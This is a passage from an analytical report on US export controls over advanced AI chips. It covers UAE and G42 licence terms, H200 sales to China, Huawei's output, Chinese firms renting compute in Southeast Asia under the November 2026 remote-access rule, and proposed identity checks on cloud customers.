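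Both projects had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state, years of planning, individually negotiated licences and constant professional advice. A smaller buyer would have to spread similar fixed costs over far fewer chips, so its compliance cost per chip could be many times higher.

### Access without a licence

In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first Nvidia chips had arrived. He said of his country's choice of American technology, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying." On 10 July BIS removed the licence requirement for selected buyers (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

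| Buyer in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | No licence needed |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS approves the company |

A company can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. Restrictions on forbidden users and uses still apply to companies on the list. Al Kaissi said that G42 would keep its security measures.

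BIS expected the change to eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year. But applications could take months and were often delayed, so buyers may value the time saved more than the reduced paperwork. The change also meant that BIS could no longer stop an individual shipment to G42 by refusing a licence, though it kept some influence through the expiry date.

Compliance was only one reason for the better terms. The Wall Street Journal story links them to Emirati support for the United States in its war with Iran, including dozens of airstrikes and help keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In January 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats call this a major conflict of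 interest, and the White House denies any conflict. A buyer with equally good security but no military, oil route or investment fund might not have got the same access.

The July rule also requires G42 and Core42 to apply to BIS to keep their status if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Export-control specialists interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a clause and did not know how a company could satisfy it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated a plan for mostly American ownership. G42 has said only that it has substantial American ties and will comply with applicable requirements.

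American ownership of G42 could be a much bigger sacrifice for the Emirati government than inspections. G42 is meant to show that a country other than the United States or China can be a major force in AI, which is harder to argue if Americans own it. The UAE would have to weigh that loss against access to the chips, and it has fewer alternatives than it did before G42 broke with China.

### What Huawei could offer instead

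Huawei's cloud business extended its AI model service to nine more countries in April 2026, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Customers use the models over a network, so they don't need to buy chips. Huawei had also deployed about 300 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems, which join many processors into one large machine, and announced a cluster of 500,000 processors for late 2026. Alvarez & Marsal present these developments as serious competition for American suppliers but do not say how many of the Atlas systems, if any, are in the Gulf.

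Huawei is unlikely to export many chips, because its production falls far short of demand in China. G42 could perhaps have bought some Huawei chips, but an order to match 35,000 GB300s would have competed with orders from Chinese AI companies.

The Gulf sales support the claim that buyers accept intrusive conditions when nobody else can supply a comparable product. They provide little evidence of what buyers would do if Huawei had plenty to sell. Saudi Arabia's behaviour suggests that buyers might then resist such conditions. It held out against American nuclear terms when it could buy reactors from other sellers, but the Saudi university KAUST accepted a demanding licence for its supercomputer.

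On 16 November 2026 the UAE, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes its aim as stopping unauthorised transfers and misuse. Common terms among the signatories could make it harder for a data-centre company to avoid a condition by moving from one signatory country to another, but they would not bind Huawei, because China has not signed.

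### The terms for H200 sales to China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The detailed terms followed on 15 January 2026 in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before then, BIS presumed that it would refuse an application for such a sale. It now judged each one on its merits if the exporter met certain conditions, of which these are the main ones:

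- The chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- Sales to China do not delay American orders, and China receives at most half as much of the product, measured by TPP, as customers in the United States have received.
- The buyer has no forbidden military or weapons use, and screens its own customers to keep forbidden users from reaching the chips remotely.
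- The exporter gives BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other countries, and describes the physical security at the buyer's site.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment in the United States.

A buyer that rented out its chips also had to promise not to pass the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission. The United States charged a 25 per cent tariff on chips that entered the country for testing, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters story published by Republic World. The story also reports that the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

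The change applied only to chips for use in China and Macau. BIS still presumed it would refuse a licence if a Chinese company wanted the same chips for its own data centre in another country.

Washington's published terms required Chinese buyers to disclose their customers and security arrangements, but did not require the continuous tracking that G42, a company in a friendly country, was planning. Washington also offered the Chinese buyers an older chip.

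### Why most of the chips never arrived

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips by the end of December 2025, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, which cites Reuters. Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 per chip, which buyers found attractive because the H200 was roughly six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier export rules.

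These orders came before BIS published its terms, so they don't prove that the buyers would have accepted all of the terms. Later purchases are better evidence. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026, according to another Reuters story, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Few buyers would pay that much if a Chinese chip worked as well.

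| H200 sales to China | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders by December 2025 | More than 2 million |
| Approved by the US government | Nearly 900,000 (all AI chips) |
| In Hong Kong, awaiting entry to mainland China | About 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Obtained by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

The figure for US approvals comes from Hindustan Times, in a Wall Street Journal story on the November rule.

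Beijing caused most of the gap between approvals and deliveries. In December 2025, officials from two Chinese ministries asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and what for. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the officials were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models. Beijing wanted them to use mainly Chinese processors for inference, which means running a trained model.

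This guidance let Chinese companies import American chips for the work in which Chinese chips were weakest, and left the rest of the market to Chinese chipmakers. That looks more like industrial policy than a reaction to American end-use verification conditions.

Security may also have mattered. In August 2025, before the H200 terms existed, Beijing told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips over security concerns, which left some 700,000 H20s unused. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* mentions earlier reports that the United States was adding tracking devices to AI hardware bound for China, so fear of tracking may have been part of Beijing's objection. Beijing still held the H200s back in January, even though the terms required no tracking. However, the terms required every shipment to pass through the United States for testing, which probably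 did not reassure officials who suspected hidden devices.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The announcement came days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and the most vocal advocate of sales to China, lost his post as chief executive. Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export controls. The company may have wanted to avoid political trouble over a product that Beijing was mostly keeping out anyway.

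Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, said that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's accounts are only loosely consistent with this. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but that figure covers more than the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If the sales had all been H200s at the planned price, they would have amounted to about 89,000 chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at that price, so most of them cannot have been part of that quarter's sales.

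Until November 2026, the Chinese government was the main obstacle to American chip sales in China. Lighter American terms would probably not have brought in many more chips, so the low deliveries are poor evidence that Chinese companies reject customer checks. Now that Nvidia has withdrawn, sales might not restart even if the Chinese government changes its position.

Reuters reported in October 2026 that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with export rules. The order was worth over $35 billion at list price. If Nvidia delivers the cards, buyers who could not get the H200 will have switched to another chip from the same American supplier. The displacement rate would not include this switch, because it counts only sales by other suppliers.

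### How much Huawei can replace

Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026. If all of them had gone to companies that had ordered H200s but not received them, they would have replaced at most 37.5 per cent of the two million H200s ordered.

The lost H200 sales probably had a much smaller effect, because Huawei could have sold its whole output anyway. When a rival is sold out, a buyer who turns to it takes a chip that another buyer would have had, so the total number of chips in use doesn't rise. Nvidia's lost sales could increase Huawei's later production, since steady demand makes it easier to invest. But US controls on chip-making equipment limit how fast Huawei can expand, however much money it has.

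Huawei's output is less than the total Chinese supply of AI chips because other Chinese companies also make them. Alibaba, for example, has a new chip, the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful in China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

Chinese chips are also slower. Nvidia's H200 is two generations behind the company's best chip, but Reuters reports that it has capabilities Chinese alternatives have yet to match. Huawei plans two new chips for 2027, both behind Nvidia's leading products on published specifications. Huawei compensates by connecting very large numbers of chips. It has installed many of them at a site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China, but the research firm Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American data centre.

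Several Chinese AI companies have had less compute than they wanted. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing a model in July 2026 and limited customers' usage after another release in October. DeepSeek restricted its chatbot from mid-November to free up compute for training. Engineers at Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba said that shortages had slowed their research over the past year. Most of this happened before the November rule could have had any effect.

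DeepSeek is also the main test of Huawei's chips. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that it was training its next flagship model, V5, on them. If DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Huawei hardware and the model is competitive, that would show that Chinese chips are good enough for training that Chinese laboratories have mostly done on Nvidia chips. It would not show that Huawei can make enough chips for everyone else.

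Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) lists Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong. The figures give a rough idea of how the company's business there has changed.

| Period | Revenue from China, $ billion | Share of Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.1 | 26% |
| 2022 | 5.8 | 21.5% |
| 2023 | 10.3 | 17% |
| 2024 | 17.1 | 13% |
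| 2025, nine months | 11.3 | 7.6% |

Nvidia's sales to China more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. China's percentage of Nvidia's total sales fell over that period only because sales elsewhere grew much faster, so the fall does not support the common claim that controls cost Nvidia the Chinese market. The figures for 2025 point to a real decline, and by the third quarter the H20 brought in only about $50 million. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, which these percentages do not measure, would better indicate how far Chinese buyers have moved to Huawei.

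### Would more American chips have kept China dependent?

Huang argued that China should keep relying on American technology instead of developing chips outside US control. A company that can buy good Nvidia chips has less reason to settle for Huawei's, or to help improve them by adapting its software and reporting faults. Huawei then has less revenue and less customer feedback. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a related argument for the January terms, saying that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

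Chinese officials seem to have believed the same thing, since in December 2025 they hesitated to allow imports of the H200 for fear that it would slow the growth of China's own chip industry. Their fear is good evidence for the first half of Huang's argument, because they know that industry well and had nothing to gain by agreeing with Nvidia. But the policy has a weakness, because if American chips hold back Chinese ones, a government that wants its own supply has a reason to keep them out, as Beijing did.

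Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, replies that Beijing had already chosen to steal the technology, build it or both, because its leaders will not depend on the democratic world. If he is right, selling H200s gives China more compute now without delaying its own chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips eventually. But he added that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", so he does not think they can yet.

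The two sides disagree mainly about whether American sales affect how fast China reaches its goal. Rui Ma, who runs a research firm on Chinese technology, thinks tighter controls could speed up China's progress by making Chinese companies take chip development more seriously, though she doesn't expect quick results. For the next year or two, Kuiken's side has the better argument. As long as a lack of equipment limits Huawei's production, extra customers can't raise it much, and Beijing has shown that it will turn away American chips when it wants to. Over five or ten years, the money and experience from those customers could matter much more.

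Huawei's plans offer one way to test this. If Huawei raises its production targets when Washington tightens controls and lowers them when Washington loosens controls, American policy affects the pace. If the targets stay the same, Beijing's decision matters more. Huawei announced its chips for 2027 to 2029 in September 2026, so that plan cannot be a response to the November rule, though it could be a response to the controls that began in 2022.

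Beijing's treatment of the H200s in Hong Kong would also indicate how it weighs access to American chips against self-supply, provided that Nvidia and Washington still allow their delivery. Chinese companies now expect to lose much of the compute they rented abroad. If Beijing lets the chips in, that would suggest it still needs American hardware enough to set aside its worries about dependence. If it leaves them in storage while DeepSeek rations access to its chatbot, that would suggest it is willing to accept a serious shortage of compute for the sake of self-supply.

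The most direct test would be to compare Huawei chip purchases over the following years between Chinese companies that received H200s and similar ones that did not. If Huang's argument is right, the companies with H200s would buy fewer Huawei chips. But if officials made imports conditional on purchases of Chinese chips, as they considered doing, the same companies would buy more of both, and the comparison would reflect Beijing's rule rather than the buyers' preferences.

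## Chinese AI firms renting compute in third countries

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan. For about three years, American rules restricted purchases but mostly did not restrict rentals. The November 2026 rule was the first binding condition aimed at rentals, so it is a more direct test of how compute buyers respond to a new condition than reactors or machine tools are, although the test had been running for just two weeks by early December.

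### Why renting replaced buying

In October 2023, BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. As National Law Review points out, this wording did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and delivered only their computing power. Older BIS advice, quoted by WilmerHale, put computing services outside the export rules, which suggested that this arrangement was allowed. BIS now claims that the 2023 wording always covered some rentals, but did not enforce it that way.

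Chinese companies could also rent better chips than they could buy. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, they could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and licences for the older H200 reportedly capped each customer at 75,000 chips. Rented compute had no cap and included Blackwells.

Chinese companies also could not own chips abroad, though they could rent H200s in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites a disclosure in the US House of Representatives on 19 November 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS had returned every application without acting on it.

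Alibaba and ByteDance had been moving the training of new models to Southeast Asia, and Digital Watch's *AI development by Chinese companies shifts abroad*, which relays a Financial Times report, says the move accelerated after Washington limited sales of the H20 chip in April 2025. That timing fits the idea that firms rent compute when chips are harder to buy. But Blackwell chips also reached data centres in large numbers that year, and they would have attracted tenants even without the limits.

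Chinese companies can probably use overseas chips for large training runs despite signal delays, because the chips exchange data mostly with each other inside the site, so the distance to the customer matters little. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, cited signal delays as a reason to doubt that overseas chips could be used this way. A reader of the article suggested that China's own limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

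So the ban on purchases cost these buyers little performance.

### Who rented what

The known arrangements range from a start-up's few thousand chips to some of the largest data centres in Asia.

| Tenant | Operator and place | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | A data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Reported November 2025 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s, for $1.2 billion | December 2025 |
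| Probably ByteDance | DayOne, two sites in Johor, Malaysia | The two largest sites in Johor | Growing through 2026 |
| Tencent | Oracle | 100,000 chips for five years | Cancelled early November 2026 |

The first two come from Tan. INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that trained AI systems for finance and science. Its deal was small by industry standards but large relative to the November rule's new threshold. National Law Review gives a figure of 36,000 TPP for a B200, a type of Blackwell chip. At that rate, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would provide about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 would provide 540 million, or 45 times.

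ByteDance's presence in Johor is partly an inference. DayOne earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer it describes as "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", and ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance. ChinaTalk calculates from data by the research firm Epoch AI that sites with likely Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added compute equal to about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026.

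Epoch tracks overseas compute at sites with links to Chinese tenants. About 94 per cent of it is at three sites in Johor, two belonging to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres, and most of the rest is at an Oracle site on Batam. If those figures are right, officials who inspected these four sites would see nearly all the large-scale renting that outsiders know about, but not what Chinese companies rent in small lots from neoclouds.

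### How much compute China reaches this way

Nobody has a count of how much compute Chinese AI firms rent in third countries. When ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, none would answer. Researchers therefore estimate the amount from press reports, tender documents and guesses about how many chips a building holds.

ChinaTalk's April estimate has the most fully described method. It converts all chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on eight-bit numbers by the H100's. For rented compute, it lists the known clusters, gives each a range of plausible sizes, and applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. A simulation draws a random value from each range, adds them up, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median result was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from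 600,000 to 1.8 million.

The multiplier is a guess, and the largest source of uncertainty was a single ByteDance cluster run by Oracle in Johor. New information can also change such estimates substantially. After news of the alleged Super Micro plot, the same author raised an estimate of the compute smuggled into China in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

A second ChinaTalk article, by a colleague, estimated China's total compute from how much Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two estimates were made independently, and both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The second involved more guesswork, and its author acknowledges that errors in the two estimates could happen to cancel out. Agreement on the total is also only weak evidence for the estimate of how much of that compute is rented.

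In a forecast published in October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews, citing a South China Morning Post report.

| Estimate | Period | Rented compute, million H100-equivalents | All Chinese compute, million H100-equivalents | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April | Early 2026 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 37% |
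| Institute for Progress, October | 2026 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November | November 2026 | About 1.2 | About 6 | About 20% |
| Institute for Progress, October | End of 2027 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 32% |

The shares are calculated from the totals, except in the third row, where the total is calculated from ChinaTalk's share of "roughly a fifth". The last row is the source of the claim that renting could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, which CNA also reports.

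The three estimates for 2026 are fairly close on rented compute but far apart on total compute, so the percentages are less reliable than the chip numbers. The chip numbers are also hard to reconcile with Epoch's data. If the 700,000 H100-equivalents around Johor and Batam arrived at an even pace, about 420,000 came after April. Adding them to the April estimate gives 1.45 million, not 1.2 million. The April estimate may have been too high, or some of the new capacity may not serve Chinese tenants.

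Rented chips matter more for the most demanding work than their share of the total suggests, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute that Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models. That is roughly what the American company Anthropic was using for all purposes at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those chips could have been rented or smuggled.

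The Institute for Progress made its forecast before the November rule and assumed that renting would stay legal. In the forecast, rented compute accounts for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China gains. If renting stopped completely and nothing replaced it, China would have 6 million at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million, about a third less but still 30 per cent more than it had in 2026.

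ChinaTalk modelled how much the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. By the end of 2028, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops would add slightly more than a month to the delay. If the relationship is roughly linear, the rule would have to stop a little over half of rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

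A delay in getting compute may not delay Chinese models' capabilities by the same amount. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much training compute as China, yet the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. It attributes part of the small gap to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

### The first weeks of the rule

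Chinese companies were looking hard for compute before the rule. In April, ChinaTalk said it had heard many stories of them persistently asking neoclouds for capacity, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI data centres, expected large Chinese companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029.

The following observations all date from 2026.

| Date | Observation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
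| Early November | Oracle cancelled its lease to Tencent after US officials raised concerns | ChinaTalk |
| Early November | Nvidia told operators to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies | Press report |
| Week of 16 November | Bankers reassessed loans for Aolani Cloud, which was to supply ByteDance | One unnamed person |
| Week of 16 November | Chinese firms explored data centres in the United States and Europe | Unnamed insiders |
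| 18 November | Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China" | Call with investors |
| 19 November | Alibaba said the rule could affect some data-centre plans abroad | Company statement |
| 26 November | Zhipu's next model was behind schedule | Unnamed sources |

Suppliers and lenders acted before tenants did. Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease although no rule yet required it to. An Aolani spokesman said the company was working to stay compliant, according to the Wall Street Journal's account of the Aolani loans, carried by Hindustan Times. A tenant in ByteDance's position may never get to choose between accepting a condition and leaving, because its landlord can't borrow the money to buy the chips.

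Nvidia's demand, reported in Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, was much looser than the rule that followed. It limited only the share of an operator's compute that Chinese companies could rent, so an operator with 100,000 H100s could rent them 49,000, about 65 times what the rule allows without a licence. The demand did match the older control as BIS now reads it, which applies when one Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre. Nvidia may have been anticipating that reading. DayOne would have failed Nvidia's test if its largest customer is ByteDance.

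Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that Chinese companies would have less advanced compute "no matter when you actually started leasing", so he did not expect older contracts to give much protection. He thought the training of Tencent's next models would probably be delayed. Executives have little reason to give shareholders false bad news, although Lau may also have hoped that US officials would hear him.

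These are still expectations. The rule gives existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, as BIS confirmed in guidance on 1 December, so few had to cut off customers in November. A fall in the compute that Chinese companies actually use should appear only in the spring, unless worried operators cut customers off early.

The delay at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, is poor evidence for the same reason. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model was due in November and that the new restrictions could push it into 2027. The rule took effect that same month, so the model was probably late already. American companies had also been disrupting distillation by Chinese developers, including Zhipu, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects this to slow interim releases sooner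 than the loss of compute does.

Comparing companies over the next year should distinguish the two causes. According to Paul Triolo, a consultant Lin interviewed, Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on Chinese hardware. If the rule has a strong effect, Moonshot's next flagship model should be delayed more than DeepSeek's. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute.

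Company size could confound that comparison. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* predicts that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance will cope best, since they reportedly hold large stocks of Nvidia chips and get priority for Chinese ones. It predicts that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu will be among the worst hit, because they have no other business to support them and need new models to raise money. Alibaba would then be a heavy renter that suffers little. It also designs chips, and the article predicts that it will train more of its Qwen models on them, which counts as building instead of buying in the earlier model.

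### Where a tenant can still go

When a tenant loses one landlord, its next step depends on whether the condition binds the landlord or the chip.

If Washington had put its condition only on American cloud companies, a Chinese firm renting from Oracle could have moved to a Singaporean operator with the same Nvidia chips. It would have had to copy its data and sign a new contract, but its software would have run as before. In the earlier example, a chip cost 60 and was worth 100 to a buyer who valued its forbidden use. If switching operators cost 5, the firm would still be 35 ahead. The rule would mostly have transferred revenue from American clouds to foreign ones, with a displacement rate close to 100 per cent in both capability and units.

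The November rule applies to anyone who holds the chip after export, whether an American company abroad or, as WilmerHale notes, an operator that had no part in importing it. The Singaporean operator therefore faces the same condition as Oracle. The tenant's best legal alternative outside the United States is then a slower Chinese chip, which is worth 10 to the buyer in the example and is available only if Huawei has one to spare. The rule on American satellite parts worked in a similar way, but Washington has an advantage here because satellite makers could find other parts, whereas a neocloud that gives up Nvidia chips has little else to rent out.

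The rule does not cover chips in American data centres, because they have never left the country, so Chinese companies can still rent them. Tan warned in May that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States. Space is not the main obstacle, since SemiAnalysis expected Chinese companies' overseas leasing to reach nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, while ChinaTalk expects American data-centre capacity to be 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. But American AI companies also want that capacity, and landlords may not want Chinese tenants after seeing Oracle cancel a lease. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the rules on such rentals, and signing a five-year contract before then would be unwise.

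Chinese companies seem to share that worry. Insiders told the Wall Street Journal that companies were considering American and European data centres "through local entities without obvious ties to China". Hiding the parent company would get around the rule in Europe. They wouldn't need to hide it under the rule in the United States, so they presumably expect landlords there to refuse them or officials to close the gap in the rule. The insiders also called these arrangements risky and doubted that anyone could find clusters large enough to train new models.

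Another suggestion is that middlemen could lease compute in Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States and counts access through intermediaries, so a middleman in either country would have to stay below the threshold or conceal the real user. Staying below the threshold works for a small company but not for the whole industry, because replacing 1.2 million H100s at 757 per data centre would take nearly 1,600 data centres, few of them useful for training a large model.

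ByteDance may have a better option, because the rule requires no licence for compute that serves only a commercial recommender system, and recommending short videos is ByteDance's main business. But the same chips can train a language model at night, so someone would have to check what they are being used for. Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of check lowest. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, said that a broad reading of the exception would make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Because so much of the visible renting is at DayOne's two sites, BIS's reading of the exception could determine how much effect the rule has.

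Host governments can also help or hinder enforcement. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations. Malaysia has a lot to lose whether or not it enforces the rules, because it earns money from Chinese tenants and needs American chips to serve them.

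Enforcement in Washington is also uncertain. BIS has to enforce the rule but did not write it. Its announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and has not published the factors it will use to decide them. ChinaTalk reports that President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang about a week after the rule came out, and cites this as a reason to doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce it. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation over Nvidia chips, shows that some capacity was already reaching Chinese firms through intermediaries.

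### Should renting have stayed legal?

Tan's article presents both sides of a debate that began in Congress before the rule. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote access as an export wherever the data centre is, including in the United States.

Opponents of restrictions on renting compute to Chinese firms argued that renting let the US government monitor what those firms were doing. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' work, but they are technically able to, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect intelligence from American providers about foreigners abroad. The government can learn much less about a Chinese laboratory that trains its models in its own building in Inner Mongolia.

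The argument that renting lets American agencies monitor Chinese companies' use of compute is good for data centers in Virginia but weak for those in Johor. Tan thinks Chinese companies most likely chose third countries because American agencies have less legal and practical reach there. The public evidence also doesn't suggest that anyone was watching closely. When ChinaTalk published its estimate in April, it could only hope that the government had a better one in secret. Requiring compute providers to report large Chinese customers would have given more visibility than an open market did, without ending the renting.

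The second argument against a ban was financial. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers were to use much of the new compute. A ban also costs the host countries revenue. For chip sellers, at least, the loss is smaller than it appears as long as other buyers are waiting for the same chips. Supporters of a ban add that earning this revenue harms American developers, because Chinese developers who train on American chips compete with them, often at lower prices.

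The effect on Washington's influence is harder to settle. Nvidia says that access creates dependence, while supporters of a ban say that access deprives Washington of a bargaining tool. Events in 2026 mostly favour the supporters of a ban. Beijing kept most of the H200s out while Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad, although its wish to protect Chinese chipmakers would also explain this. Tan points out that Congress could have given BIS the power to restrict renting without requiring its use, which would have kept a threat in reserve. The November rule went further, but its licences are decided case by case, so Washington can still offer access to individual tenants in exchange for concessions.

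A ban also risks retaliation. When the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China responded with broad limits on rare-earth exports. China makes 93 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which American weapons makers need. The two governments have suspended these measures but not repealed them. China's commerce ministry called the November rule an abuse of export controls. Operators with Chinese tenants therefore have another reason to question whether the rule will last, since the United States could give it up in the next round of talks.

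Some opponents thought the problem was too small to justify these measures. That was a fair point about INF Tech, whose 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train one. It doesn't hold for Tencent's planned 100,000 chips or for the sites in Johor.

One argument for closing the route is that if a Chinese company's use of a chip is dangerous enough to ban the sale, the same use should not be acceptable when the chip is in Indonesia. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said in Asia Times that foreign countries should not be able to get round export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet". Remote access is less useful for some military purposes, such as weapons that must work without a network connection, but Tan considers it more than enough for intelligence analysis and for training the most advanced models.

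The consistency argument applies to Virginia as much as to Johor, and the November rule doesn't meet it. Republican Senator Dave McCormick, who supports the Remote Access Security Act, said that BIS had no authority under current law to require a licence for remote access. If a court agreed with him, it could strike down the rule, leaving the gap it was meant to close open in both Virginia and Johor.

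How the rule works in practice will depend partly on which argument the administration believes. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between using the controls in bargaining with China and enforcing them firmly, with a middle path more likely than either. A compute provider in Johor would have to apply for a licence by February without knowing which approach the administration will take.

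## Identity checks on cloud customers

A data-centre operator can comply with a limit on Chinese tenants only if it knows who its tenants are. In January 2024, almost three years before the November rule, the US government proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers, storage and networks on which customers run software they choose.

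BIS worried about foreign hackers who rented American servers for attacks and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. It also worried that a foreign customer might rent enough compute to train an AI model that could help with such attacks.

### The proposal of January 2024

Every new customer would have had to give a name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses from which it used the account. The provider would then have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who owned at least 25 per cent of a customer or had substantial control over it. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

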